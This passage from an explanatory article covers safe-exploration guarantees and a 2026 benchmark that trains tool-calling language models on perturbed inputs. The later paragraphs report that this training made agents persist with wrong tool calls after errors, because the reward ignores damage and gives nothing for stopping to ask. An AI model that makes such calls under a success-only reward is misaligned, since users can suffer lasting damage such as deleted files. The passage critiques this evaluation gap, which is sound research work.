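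They prove that the agent eventually matches its best mentor and that the agent's own policy never causes a simple event before a mentor has. The guarantee is far from practical, because the agent's ideal form cannot be computed. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it, and these takeovers become rare only very slowly. With the schedule in their theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, the mentor would still control about 70 per cent of steps after a million steps. The share would fall to about 4 per cent after a trillion steps, or roughly 1,600 years of driving for a car that acts 20 times a second.

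### Agents that call software tools

Researchers have also applied domain randomization to language models that use software tools. Such a model reads a request and a list of tools, then outputs the name of one tool and the arguments to give it. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) varied the text that the model reads, rather than mass and friction. It added typing errors to requests, decoy tools with the same or similar names, and misleading notes about a tool's cost or speed, each kind based on a documented failure.

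They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 altered examples and compared it with a model trained by the same recipe on unaltered ones. Neither model trained on errors that occur while a tool is running. In one group of tests, the first call returned an error of this kind, such as a timeout or a refused login, and the model had one more turn to make a correct call.

On unaltered requests, the two models were about equally accurate, at 64.3 and 63.8 per cent. After a runtime error, accuracy was about 41 per cent for the model trained on altered examples and 32 per cent for the other. Randomized training therefore helped with a kind of disturbance it had not included, though the drop in accuracy after an error was only about 27 per cent smaller than without it.

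Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to persistence, and their error counts support this. Of 1,194 tests with runtime errors, the model trained on unaltered examples failed 808, making a wrong call in 428 and no call in 380. The model trained on altered examples failed 702, making a wrong call in about 462 and no call in 240. Training on altered examples thus made the model less restrained, since it gave up less often and made more wrong calls.

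The benchmark could not have rewarded restraint, because it measures only task success. A correct second call earns full credit, while a wrong call and no call both earn zero. Stopping to ask the user also earns zero, though it may be the right response to a refused login. The training reward likewise depends on whether tool names and arguments are correct, and doesn't penalize the damage a wrong call might do. The agent therefore has no reason to hold back, unlike the driver in the hidden-limit example.

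To test for restraint, researchers would need tasks in which some calls, such as deleting a file, do lasting damage. The tasks would also need an option to stop or ask that earns partial credit, like Mohammedalamen and colleagues' help action. Researchers would have to count harmful calls as well as completed tasks, both on ordinary requests and after errors that training never included.
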